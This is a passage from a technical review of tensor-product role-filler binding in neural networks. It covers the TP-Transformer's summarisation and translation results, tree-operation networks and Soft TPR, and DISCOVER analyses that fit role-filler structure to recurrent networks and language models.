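In the TP-Transformer that Jiang and colleagues built for summarising, each head forms its role as a weighted mix of vectors from a learned dictionary of 50, an idea from Palangi and colleagues' question-answering network. During training, each mix came to rely almost entirely on one vector, which got a weight above 0.98 more than 90% of the time. Palangi and colleagues had needed a penalty to get this effect, but Jiang and colleagues did not. Since each of the eight heads selects its role separately, a layer can still produce 50⁸ (about 39 trillion) combined roles.

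They trained this network, the 2019 design and an ordinary transformer on four collections of texts. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Texts | Transformer | 2019 design | Role dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (XSum) | 34.46 | 32.01 | 35.84 |
| WikiHow instructions | 35.91 | 30.13 | 36.70 |
| Scientific papers | 38.01 | 34.68 | 38.36 |
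| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 41.22 | 40.68 | 41.01 |

The network with a role dictionary beat the ordinary transformer on three of the four collections. Its largest gains were on BBC articles and WikiHow instructions, whose summaries copy little from the source. This fits the theory that roles help a network combine separate facts into a new sentence. However, the network with roles had 64.3 million weights, compared with 60.5 million for the ordinary transformer, and Jiang and colleagues chose its dictionary size from five options by validation score.

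The 2019 design came last on every collection, even with more weights than either of the other two models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that continuous roles, which can take any value, don't suit summarising. But their own network also combines the heads before binding, and it adds the unbound filler to the result, so a role close to zero no longer erases what attention retrieved. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The result does show that multiplying attention's output by a learned role vector can make a transformer worse.

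People who compared 120 pairs of summaries from each of two collections had only slight preferences. For BBC articles, they preferred the role-dictionary network's grammar 47 times and the ordinary transformer's 39 times. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance almost half the time. For WikiHow, they preferred the role-dictionary network's summaries overall 59 times and the ordinary transformer's 43 times, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in seven. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, although Jiang and colleagues describe both as significant.

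They also tested what the roles and fillers encode by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some property from a network's vectors while the network itself stays fixed. The properties here concern the next word in the summary. In the last layer, the classifiers had these F1 scores:

| Property | Roles | Fillers | Bound result | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 56.0 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
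| Grammatical relation to another word | 60.8 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Who did what to whom | 71.8 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 42.2 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |

The fillers predicted all four properties better than the roles did, including the grammatical ones. This is expected because the network computes the roles from the fillers, so the roles can't contain information that the fillers lack. Jiang and colleagues interpret the roles as carrying grammar and the fillers as carrying meaning, because the roles did worst on names. But the tasks have different sets of labels, so a score of 42 on one may be harder to reach than 56 on another. The roles clearly contain some grammatical information, but the fillers still contain it too.

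### Languages with long words

Soulos, Rao and colleagues (2022) made the best-controlled comparison in *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages*. They translated English into Turkish and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of eastern Canada. Both languages build long words from a root and a series of suffixes. The Turkish word *anlatmayacak* ("will not tell") combines "understand", "cause to", "not" and a future ending, and a single Inuktitut word can mean "He said he wanted to go to the landing strip". Soulos and colleagues hoped that separate roles and fillers would help a network generalise compositionally, by attaching a familiar suffix to a root it had never appeared with in training.

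They used continuous roles, as in 2019, but added the unbound filler to the result. They also widened the ordinary transformer's heads from 64 entries to 80, so that both networks had 74.4 million weights. For the smaller datasets, they trained each network three times. BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100, and the figures after ± are standard deviations:

| Target language and training pairs | Word splitting | Transformer | TP-Transformer |
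|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, 1.3 million | By frequency | 7.5 ± 0.43 | 8.44 ± 0.25 |
| Turkish, 1.3 million | By meaning | 16.63 ± 0.19 | 16.89 ± 0.07 |
| Inuktitut, 1.3 million | By frequency | 14.51 ± 0.69 | 15.44 ± 0.21 |
| Inuktitut, 1.3 million | By meaning | 17.26 ± 0.48 | 18.60 ± 0.26 |
| Turkish, 4 million | By frequency | 18.70 | 18.86 |
| Turkish, 29 million | By frequency | 20.95 | 21.31 |

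The second column shows how a program divided words into pieces before training. Splitting by frequency finds common strings of letters, whereas splitting by meaning uses a parser to separate the root from the suffixes.

The TP-Transformer had the higher BLEU score in every comparison Soulos and colleagues made, including several that are not in the table. Three runs are few, but the gaps on the small datasets are two to four times their standard errors, so at least some of the advantage is probably real, though it is small. For Turkish with little data, splitting words by meaning added nine points to the ordinary transformer's score, while the TP-Transformer's roles added less than one. With more data, the roles added between 0.2 and 0.4 points, based on a single run per network.

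It is less clear that the roles helped in the way Soulos and colleagues hoped. If the roles made it easier to combine roots with suffixes, the TP-Transformer's advantage should grow as words get longer. But with 29 million training pairs, it stayed at around 0.4 points for most sentences and was largest for those with the simplest words. With 4 million pairs, it showed no clear trend. Splitting words by meaning did help more as words became more complex, at least with the larger dataset.

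Turkish raters who saw only the translations found fewer word-order problems in the TP-Transformer's output. When words were split by frequency, though, they found the ordinary transformer's output slightly more fluent. A linguist who compared the translations with the English mostly found no clear difference in how well they preserved the meaning. So the roles may help a network write well-formed Turkish without helping it preserve the meaning of the English. The test sentences were ordinary sentences from the same sources as the training data, so a better BLEU score doesn't show that either network can handle combinations it has never seen.

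### What better training does for ordinary transformers

A gain of one or two points looks less impressive next to what ordinary transformers can gain from better training. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, argued that researchers had been testing compositional generalisation against badly configured transformers, often with settings borrowed from machine translation. They improved the settings and retrained ordinary transformers, along with a variant that uses the same weights in every layer:

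| Test | Earlier transformer | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| Editing lists, new combinations (PCFG) | 72% | 96% |
| Editing lists, longer inputs (PCFG) | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
| Questions into database queries, new combinations (CFQ) | 19% | 20% |

Much of the gain on COGS came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the score on ordinary validation sentences no longer improved. But every reasonable network gets almost 100% on those sentences early on, while its score on new combinations is still rising. Turning off this early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code raised accuracy from 35% to 65%. Changing how the network scales its word vectors relative to its positional encodings, together with a few other settings, raised it further, to about 80%.

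The random seed also had a large effect. When Csordás and colleagues changed it from 1 to 2 in Kim and Linzen's original code, accuracy dropped to 2.5%. Their own results are mostly averages over five runs, and on COGS the runs agreed closely.

Relative positional encoding, which represents the distance between two positions instead of where each one is in the text, was the most useful change for longer inputs. Sharing weights across layers often helped too. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has to learn an operation separately, so a network trained on "reverse" only as the first step may not be able to apply it as the third. With shared weights, an operation learned in one layer is available in all of them, so the network can reuse familiar operations in a new order without separate role vectors.

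On CFQ, these methods raised accuracy on outputs longer than those in training from about 66% to 81%, but they hardly helped with new combinations. When SCAN's training commands required at most 22 actions, as in Lake and Baroni's original test, the best score was 20%. Csordás and colleagues think a network still struggles when a particular combination of rules is missing from its training data.

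They didn't test the TP-Transformer, and they used only two types of question from the Mathematics Dataset, training a separate network on each. Shared weights and relative positions raised accuracy on numbers larger than those in training from 89% to 97% for addition and subtraction, and from 12% to 75% for questions such as "what is the tens digit of 3585792?" We can't tell how much these changes would have added to the ordinary transformer's average in 2019, but the gains make it risky to attribute a two-point difference to binding.

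The translation results partly answer this objection. Both of Soulos and colleagues' networks used relative positional encoding and the TP-Transformer still did better, so its advantage there can't merely come from making up for worse information about positions. Nobody appears to have tested whether it also has an advantage on COGS or PCFG when the ordinary transformer has good settings.

### Replication and scale

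No independent group appears to have replicated the 2019 comparison. Roland Fernandez, Jianfeng Gao and Smolensky co-wrote the 2019 paper and the three later papers on arithmetic, summarising and translation. Other groups might have chosen different baselines and settings, though the overlap in authorship doesn't make the results wrong.

No large language model appears to use the TP-Transformer's roles under that name. The closest mechanism is a gate that Qiu and colleagues tested in models with 15 billion parameters. It lowered perplexity, but they explain the improvement without roles. None of the TP-Transformers described here had more than 75 million weights. In translation, their advantage shrank with more training data, which suggests that binding mainly helps a network learn from fewer examples. Large language models train on far more data, so they may benefit less from binding, but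 nobody has shown this directly.

Ordinary transformers have since outgrown the benchmark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) described routine calculation as a skill that models already had, and introduced 12,500 harder problems from school competitions. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that AI systems had scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 2019 scores are therefore of historical interest. They come from small networks that had to answer without any intermediate working.

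## Do other architectures built on tensor products handle new combinations better?

Other architectures built on tensor products handle new combinations better on at least some tests, and in a few cases they score 100% where the models they are compared with score zero. Most of these tests also use particular words, structures or combinations that were held back from training, unlike the tests of the TP-Transformer. But the designs with the largest gains also get the most help, such as a parse of every sentence or a set of exact tree operations.

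### Splitting the input into roles and fillers

Exact unbinding works for any filler in any role if the network produces the right vectors. In TPR-RNN and its successor, Fast Weight Memory, small feed-forward networks compute the roles, fillers and unbinding vectors from the input, but nothing forces them to keep information about roles and fillers separate. Suppose a network stores pairs of words and must later recall the second word from the first. The first word should be the role and the second the filler. But if each first word has only a few partners in training, the role vector can depend on both words without causing training errors. When the first word then appears with a new partner, the network computes the wrong role vector.

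For example, suppose the roles for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an unfamiliar partner shifts the role for "cat" to (0.6, 0.8). If f₁ is the partner of "cat" and f₂ the partner of "dog", unbinding "cat" gives 0.6f₁, which is still recognisable. Unbinding "dog" gives f₂ + 0.8f₁, where the 0.8f₁ is crosstalk caused by the bad split.

Park and colleagues designed a recall task to measure how well networks handle new combinations. The first words fall into three groups (X₁, X₂ and X₃) and the second words into two (Y₁ and Y₂). In training, X₁ appears only with Y₁, X₂ only with Y₂, and X₃ with both. The test pairs X₁ with Y₂. The smaller X₃ is, the less evidence the training data contains that any first word can go with any second word, and in the hardest version X₃ is empty. Fast Weight Memory performed worse as X₃ shrank. Its role vectors for different words overlapped, and they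 hardly matched the unbinding vectors for the same words.

The proposed remedy, attention-based iterative decomposition, splits the input into several pieces and makes an initial estimate of each role and filler. It then assigns each piece attention weights across the roles and fillers. These weights sum to one, so a piece that goes mostly to a role contributes little to the filler. The module updates each role and filler using an average of the pieces, weighted by attention, and repeats the process a few times. With this module, the roles for different words became nearly orthogonal and the unbinding vectors matched those roles.

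Park, Kim and Lee (2024) use a different method, D3, in *Discrete Dictionary-based Decomposition Layer for Structured Representation Learning*. Each role and filler has its own dictionary of learned keys and values. The layer turns the input into a query, finds the few keys closest to it, and builds the role or filler mainly from a weighted average of their values. A role and its unbinding vector share a dictionary, which makes them more likely to match. The network therefore builds the role for an unfamiliar pair from parts it already uses.

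In the hardest version of the recall task, D3 reached nearly 100% accuracy, while Fast Weight Memory failed with or without iterative decomposition. That failure is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which describes the accuracy of iterative decomposition as consistently high for every size of X₃.

Both papers also use a version of bAbI that swaps names between tasks, so that the test stories in a task contain names that never occurred in that task's training stories. The table shows average error rates over ten runs:

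| Network | Weights | Original names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | | 3.71% | 8.72% |
| TPR-RNN | 0.14 million | 0.79% | 8.74% |
| TPR-RNN, iterative decomposition | 0.32 million | 0.69% | 5.61% |
| TPR-RNN, D3 | 0.17 million | 0.65% | 3.50% |
| Fast Weight Memory | 0.73 million | 0.79% | 2.85% |
| Fast Weight Memory, iterative decomposition | 1.23 million | 0.45% | 1.21% |
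| Fast Weight Memory, D3 | 0.75 million | 0.75% | 1.96% |

TPR-RNN did much better than Transformer-XL on the original names but no better on the swapped ones, so its built-in binding didn't help it with unfamiliar combinations. Splitting inputs into roles and fillers more accurately did help, although iterative decomposition also more than doubled TPR-RNN's size. D3 added few weights, but its gain for Fast Weight Memory is small enough that it could be due to chance.

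It isn't always clear that cleaner roles cause the improvement. On questions about the properties of single objects in simple images, a linear transformer scored 69%. D3 raised the score to 99% when it also produced the fillers, but only to 74% when it produced just the roles and unbinding vectors. In theory, only the roles must meet strict conditions, and the fillers can be anything. On the recall task and on Wikipedia text, D3 did better without a dictionary for fillers, and Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand when each version works best. On Wikipedia text, both methods lowered a linear transformer's perplexity by only about 1%.

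### Learning which tree operation to use

A network can avoid the splitting problem if its designers supply the structure. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the Differentiable Tree Machine (DTM), which receives sentences already in the form of binary trees. Each position in a tree has its own role vector, orthogonal to all the others. Fixed matrices extract a tree's left or right branch, or join two trees into one. The network only has to learn which operations to apply to which trees.

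A memory holds the input tree and every tree the network has made since. At each step, a transformer layer looks at compressed versions of all these trees. It chooses an argument for each operation, a symbol s for the root of the joined tree, and three weights that sum to one. The new tree is

w₁ left(T₁) + w₂ right(T₂) + w₃(join(T₃, T₄) + s ⊗ r)

where r is the role of the root. Each argument is itself a weighted average of the trees in memory. The network adds the result to memory, and the tree from the last step is its answer.

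Suppose the network has to turn [A [B C]] into [[B C] A]. Early in training, its first step might put a weight of 0.2 on the left branch, A, and 0.8 on the right branch, [B C]. The new tree then has 0.2A at its root, with 0.8B and 0.8C below. This blend is useless as an answer, but like the soft selection in Palangi and colleagues' network, it lets training adjust the weights gradually. By the end of training, the weights settle close to 0 or 1. The network could then extract [B C] in the first step and A in the second, and join them in the third.

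Blending was essential during training. When Soulos and colleagues made the network choose a single operation or a single argument instead, accuracy fell below 10%, even on the training data.

They tested DTM on artificial sentences that it had to convert between grammatical trees and logical formulas. One test used adjectives that never occurred in training, and another used longer strings of adjectives, which fill new positions in the tree. A separate task gave the network a code for a series of up to four branch extractions, which it had to carry out. The table shows average accuracy over five runs:

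| Task | Test | DTM | Transformer | Tree Transformer | Tree2Tree LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences and logic | New adjectives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Active sentences and logic | New structures | 100% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Passive sentences and logic | New adjectives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passive sentences and logic | New structures | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Extracting branches | New adjectives | 94% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
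| Extracting branches | New structures | 93% | 68% | 64% | 74% |

All the networks scored at least 95% on new examples of familiar kinds. The Tree Transformer and the Tree2Tree LSTM also take trees as input, so the tree format alone doesn't explain DTM's results.

The zeros on new adjectives are partly due to how the other networks produce words. A standard transformer has output weights for each word, and if a word never occurs in training, the network learns never to output it. DTM can move a word's vector from one position to another without having been trained on that word. A transformer with a mechanism for copying words from its input would have been a fairer comparison.

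DTM also learned to insert words, although its built-in operations only extract and join trees. To make a sentence passive, it has to add "was" and "by". It learned to do this by extracting a branch that didn't exist, which gave an empty tree, and then joining two empty trees under the new word.

To find out how much the exact operations mattered, Soulos and colleagues let the network learn the operations' matrices as well. It still got 99% of the examples with new adjectives right, but its accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. The high accuracy on new adjectives makes sense because the matrices act only on roles, so they treat new fillers the same way as familiar ones. The new structures, though, used positions that were always empty in training, so the network had no examples from which to learn what the matrices should do to them.

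### Larger trees and ordinary sequences

DTM reserves memory for every position a tree might have, and it can only process trees. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) address both limits in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*. Their sparse version gives each position a role vector with a single 1 and stores only the filled positions, listing each filler with a whole-number address.

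The root has address 1. Joining two trees changes each address n in the left tree to 2n and each address n in the right tree to 2n + 1. In [A [B C]], A therefore has address 2, B has 5 and C has 7. To take the right branch, the program keeps the odd addresses above 1, subtracts 1 and halves the result, which moves B to 2 and C to 3. This gives the same result as multiplying by a large matrix, with much less computation. This method and a more compact way of summarising trees for the transformer together reduced the network from 72 million weights to 1 million and made it about 13 times as fast.

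The result is the semi-local code of the 1980s, and Soulos and colleagues acknowledge its drawback, that similar positions can't have similar roles.

To process a sentence, the network starts with a separate one-word tree for each word and can only join trees. On SCAN, it builds a tree for the sequence of actions, using a parser's trees as targets in training. The other tests are FOR2LAM, which involves translating programs from one small language to another, and GeoQuery, a set of real questions about geography that a network translates into database queries. Soulos and colleagues report the best of five runs in their main results and give averages for their own network in an appendix:

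| Test | Transformer, best | Sparse DTM, best | Sparse DTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOR2LAM, new variable name | 3% | 61% | 43% |
| SCAN, "jump" seen once | 8% | 99% | 51% |
| SCAN, "jump" never seen | 0% | 99% | 80% |
| SCAN, longer commands | 7% | 75% | 34% |
| SCAN, held-out pattern | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| SCAN, most dissimilar phrases | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| GeoQuery, familiar kinds of question | 88% | 73% | 68% |
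| GeoQuery, held-out pattern | 79% | 20% | 16% |

The network handles new words very well, at least in its best runs. But some runs never learned even the training data, so the average on ordinary SCAN commands was only 80%. The network also did no better than a transformer on the test where phrases differ as much as possible from those in training, while individual words are equally common in both. NQG, which learns an explicit grammar, got 100% on that test and on longer commands, but 0% on the held-out pattern.

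Built-in binding didn't produce the high scores by itself. When Soulos and colleagues replaced the parser's trees with generic ones that put every action at the same depth, the best score on longer commands fell from 75% to 6%. When they used generic trees and trained the network without adding random noise to the word vectors, its best score on the test where it had seen "jump" only once fell from 87% to zero.

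The sparse DTM did worse than the transformer on all four splits of GeoQuery, the only test here with natural questions. Each training set has only about 500 questions, so the result may have more to do with learning from few examples than with binding. It is still a poor sign, since the method should help most when data are scarce.

### Approximate tensor products for images

Images don't come already divided into roles and fillers. In *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024) train a network to describe an image as a set of properties, with roles such as "floor colour" and fillers such as "blue". They argue that exact tensor-product representations are hard to learn because only isolated points in the space qualify. Their Soft TPR can be any vector close to such a point.

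The network produces z from the image. It then unbinds each role, replaces each result with the nearest vector from a learned set of fillers, and binds these fillers to their roles again. This gives an exact tensor-product representation, and a second network reconstructs the image from it. Training penalises the distance between z and the exact representation.

Nothing described so far makes a role correspond to a property such as floor colour. Sun and colleagues therefore train the network on pairs of images that differ in one property, with a label for which property differs but not for its values. The filler for the corresponding role should differ between the two images more than any other filler does. If the network swaps those two fillers, it should be able to reconstruct each image from the other's representation.

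They measured how cleanly the representation separates the properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.86 on pictures of cars, against 0.66 for the best rival, and 0.83 on pictures of a robot arm, against 0.48. On simple 3D scenes a rival scored slightly higher, 0.96 against 0.93. The representations were also more useful when labelled data were scarce. With 100 labelled examples from the robot-arm pictures, a second model explained 49% of the variation in the properties using these representations, and 21% using the best rival's.

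The relaxation seems to matter, because forcing z to be almost an exact tensor-product representation reduced the separation score on the robot-arm pictures from 0.83 to 0.60. This suggests that enforcing the structure exactly can make learning harder, even if the structure is right.

These experiments don't measure compositional generalisation, however, because they don't hold back any combination of properties. Milton Montero and colleagues found that image models can separate properties well and still fail on new combinations, particularly when one property affects how another appears.

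### Attention over whole objects

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz designed TPR-Attention in 2026 for this harder case. Each object is a tensor-product representation O = Σ r ⊗ f, with roles such as colour and shape that are orthogonal and have length 1. The memory is the sum of every object's tensor product with itself:

M = Σ O ⊗ O

The two copies have different uses. The first identifies the object and the second supplies its properties. Suppose the memory holds a red circle and a yellow triangle, and the network needs the shape of the yellow object. One attention head works as follows:

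1. **Matching.** The head multiplies the first copy of each object by the role "colour" and the filler "yellow". This gives a number for each object, the inner product of "yellow" with its actual colour. If the colour vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the number is 0 for the circle and 1 for the triangle. Adding up the second copies with these weights leaves only the yellow triangle.
2. **Extraction.** Multiplying the result by the role "shape" gives the filler "triangle".
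3. **Transformation and rebinding.** The head multiplies this filler by a learned matrix H and binds the result to a new role. The output object is the sum of the results from all the heads.

The head has no softmax, so if two objects are yellow, it returns the sum of their shapes. Finding an object that is both yellow and large requires a memory built from three copies of each object's representation, O ⊗ O ⊗ O. With five roles and fillers of three entries, an object takes 15 numbers, a memory with two copies takes 225, and one with three copies takes 3,375.

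The experiments use the properties of shapes from dSprites, a standard collection of simple images. The network receives two objects and the name of a property, and must return the first object with that property taken from the second. For a green square, a red heart and the property "colour", the answer is a red square. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz held back one combination at a time: red squares, squares on the right-hand side, or large shapes on the right-hand side. That combination then appeared in the first object, in the second object or only in the answer.

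The paper compares one layer of TPR-Attention with one layer of ordinary attention and one layer of a residual network, using five random seeds. All three started from a copy of the first object, so they only had to learn what to change. TPR-Attention had the lowest loss on the held-back combinations throughout. The paper reports these results as loss curves, without accuracies, so it is hard to judge how often each network would have chosen the right shape or colour.

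The experiments also leave out the most distinctive part of the design. The memory is a plain sum of the two objects, each bound to an identifying label, and the query comes from the name of the property. The network never has to find an object by its contents, and the memory doesn't contain O ⊗ O. The remaining task suits the architecture exactly, because one head can subtract the old colour, another can add the new one, and the same two matrices work for every colour and shape, including red squares.

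In the harder version, each object has an extra component that depends on two properties, such as a random mixture of shape and colour. Changing the colour of a square then means changing this component too. TPR-Attention again had the lowest loss, and Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz believe no earlier architecture had generalised this well with interacting properties.

The random mixture is an odd test of that claim. Shapes and colours are represented by vectors with a single 1, so the mixture for each combination is its own set of entries in a random table. If those entries are independent, the training data contains no information about the mixture for red squares. When a red square appears only in the answer, any network has to guess the correct component, and a lower loss means only a guess with less error. The other interaction, between size and position, is a fairer test because it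 adds the two vectors and rescales the result, a rule that also applies to new combinations.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz acknowledge that they supplied the properties by hand instead of extracting them from images, and that the advantage may not hold when layers are stacked. They also supplied the roles, as vectors with a single 1. Each object is therefore a table with a separate row for each property, so the network doesn't have to learn to separate the properties.

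### Binding or the right decomposition?

The recall task separates these two explanations most clearly. Fast Weight Memory used the same tensor-product memory with and without D3 but handled the hardest new combinations only with D3, so binding alone was not enough. The result differed in the experiment with learned tree operations, where keeping fillers separate from roles was nearly enough for new words, but new structures required operations that the designers had worked out in advance.

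Distributed role vectors, the feature that distinguishes Smolensky's theory from older codes, don't seem to be responsible for these gains. The sparse DTM and TPR-Attention both use role vectors with a single 1, which in effect gives each position or property its own slot. On active sentences, the sparse DTM matched the original DTM's perfect scores. Soft TPR is the only design here that did better with more distributed codes. Its separation score was 0.83 instead of 0.70, but that score doesn't measure performance on new combinations.

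None of these papers compares its network with one that receives the same roles, fillers and operations but combines them without a tensor product. For TPR-Attention, a simple version of this test would give ordinary attention a separate vector for each property of each object. If ordinary attention then did as well as TPR-Attention, the advantage would come from dividing objects into properties.

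Tensor products may still be partly responsible for the success even if slots work equally well, because they turn operations on trees into linear algebra. This lets a network blend several operations and gradually learn which one to use. DTM couldn't learn its task without this blending. But the sparse version blends lists of addresses and fillers in the same way, which suggests that a network needs a structure it can add and scale, whether or not the roles are distributed.

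## Do ordinary networks learn role-filler structure without being built for it?

If ordinary networks learn to bind fillers to roles, designers have less reason to build binding in. There is good evidence that they do, at least when their inputs are simple and regular. Most of this evidence comes from DISCOVER, a method that fits a tensor-product representation to a trained network's vectors and tests whether the network still works when the fitted vectors replace its own. But a network can have vectors with role-filler structure and still fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

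### How DISCOVER works

The 2026 paper by McCoy and colleagues, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, explains the method with a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and produces a vector E with 64 entries. The second half, the decoder, receives only E and writes the reversed list. The network gets every test list right, so E must record which letters the list contains and where they are. DISCOVER tests a hypothesis about how E does this:

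1. Choose a role scheme, such as position counted from the left. The fillers are the letters.
2. Give every filler and every role a vector of 20 entries, and compute W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b for each list. The matrix W turns the 400 entries of the tensor product into 64, and b is a constant vector. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the result is as close as possible to E on average.
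3. Take lists that played no part in the fitting, compute their vectors from the formula, and feed these to the network's own decoder without any further training.
4. Count how often the decoder writes the whole output correctly.

For the list C A T S, the main role schemes give these roles:

| Role scheme | C | A | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
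| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Neighbours | start and A | C and T | A and S | T and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it amounts to adding letter vectors and loses the order of the letters. It serves as the hypothesis that the network represents no structure.

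Nothing guarantees that the formula will fit. With left-to-right roles, for example, it requires that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

because the bindings for the first Q and for S cancel out. A recurrent network is a complicated nonlinear system, and its design doesn't force its vectors to obey such equations. Yet for ten copies of the reversing network, bidirectional roles led to the right output for at least 99.98% of lists. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles did badly. This makes sense, since the network has to write the last letter first.

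The matrix W lets the formula fit a network that stores the same structure but with its vectors rotated or stretched, or with their entries in a different order. These differences don't matter because another layer could easily undo them. Without W, the formula would have to match the network's vectors entry by entry.

### Early results on recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method. They trained recurrent networks to copy, reverse, sort or interleave lists of up to six digits, where interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends. The table shows how often the decoder gave the right output when it received fitted vectors:

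| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The roles that a network learns depend on its task and its decoder. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and the sorting networks mostly discarded it. Networks whose decoders wrote their output as a tree learned roles based on tree positions, even if their encoders read from left to right. None of the role schemes fitted the networks with bidirectional decoders, although the network of this kind that the study describes in most detail also copied only 83% of lists correctly.

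Results on real sentences were much weaker. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to four sentence encoders of the time, which turned a sentence into a single vector for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. On most tests, a bag of words fitted about as well as any other scheme. Their explanation is that these tasks can be done fairly well without knowing the word order, so training did little to make the encoders learn it.

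The method requires someone to guess the right role scheme. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to find the roles by choosing among 50 unlabelled role vectors for each word. They applied it to a recurrent network that had learned SCAN and translated 98% of ordinary test commands correctly. With the learned roles, the decoder gave the right output for 94.8% of commands. The best hand-designed scheme, based on neighbouring words, reached 44%.

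The learned scheme used only 16 of the 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues found 47 rules that predict every role in 98.7% of commands. One role belongs only to the word "and", while another occurs only in commands with "after", so the decoder can use these roles to determine whether the two actions go in the order given or in reverse. Many other roles depend on position within one half of the command. The last word of each half has its own role, which is useful because "twice" and "thrice" always come last.

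### Four kinds of network on the same tasks

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the letter tasks to four architectures: recurrent networks, simple feed-forward networks and two kinds of transformer. They trained ten copies of each on copying, reversing and interleaving, which gave twelve combinations of architecture and task. An ordinary transformer keeps one vector per letter, so each vector may need to hold only a single binding. They therefore designed the second kind so that its decoder can access only the vector at the first position, which must then hold the whole list.

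With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was the restricted transformer on reversal, at 97.3%. A bag of words did badly throughout, as expected on tasks that depend on order. Roles based on neighbours always did worse than bidirectional roles, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so having more vectors to adjust doesn't by itself make a scheme more accurate.

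### Full stops in seven language models

A language model keeps a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it isn't obvious which vector might represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues looked at the full stop because each position in these models can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and the full stop is the first position where the whole sentence is available. They studied five layers in each of seven open-weight models: Gemma 3, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

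To check that the full stop's vector encodes the sentence, the researchers trained new decoders to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced more than 85% of noun lists and more than half of the longer sentences exactly.

DISCOVER then replaced the full stop's vectors with fitted ones. With the roles subject, verb and object, the decoders still reproduced every simple sentence. For noun lists, vectors fitted with twelve bidirectional roles worked about as well as the models' own, but those fitted with 301 roles based on the preceding word worked much worse. For longer sentences, bidirectional roles did better than grammatical ones, even when McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop's vectors therefore seem to store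 mainly word order.

These results show what a new decoder can extract from the vectors. They don't show whether the language model itself uses the same structure.

### Replacing a language model's input vectors

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making sentences passive, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. At all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with fitted vectors. They kept only its original vectors for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same every time, so the model had to generate its answer from the fitted vectors.

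The most successful role scheme assumes that the vector at each token holds bindings for that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines two positions, the one where the filler occurs and the one that holds the vector. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" holds "spy" in the role "subject noun, seen from the verb", and the vector at "poet" holds it in the role "subject noun, seen from the object noun". For arithmetic and programs, the roles describe positions in the formula or the code.

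With this scheme, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 points, with the largest drop in arithmetic. GPT-OSS normally solves 76% of the syllogisms and at least 94% of the problems in each of the other tasks. Schemes in which each vector holds only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine information about several tokens. In the three grammar tasks, roles based only on word order did nearly as well as the best scheme.

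The test counts correct answers and doesn't measure how much of each vector the formula explains. The formula adds one term per token, so it can't represent the product of two digits for every pair of digits. If GPT-OSS normally computes such products while reading a problem, the fitted vectors leave them out, and the model has to work out the answer from the digits when it starts writing. The results show that a sum of bindings is enough for these tasks, but the original vectors may contain much more.

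### Editing a single binding

If a vector is a sum of bindings, it should be possible to change one binding and leave the others alone. To replace the filler f with g in role r, one computes

E − W(f ⊗ r) + W(g ⊗ r)

and gives the result to the network. This changes every entry of the vector by a precise amount. Soulos and colleagues introduced these edits, which they call constituent surgery, on their SCAN network. When they replaced "opposite" with "around" in the vector for "jump opposite left", the decoder wrote the actions for "jump around left". The outputs remained mostly correct after several edits in a row.

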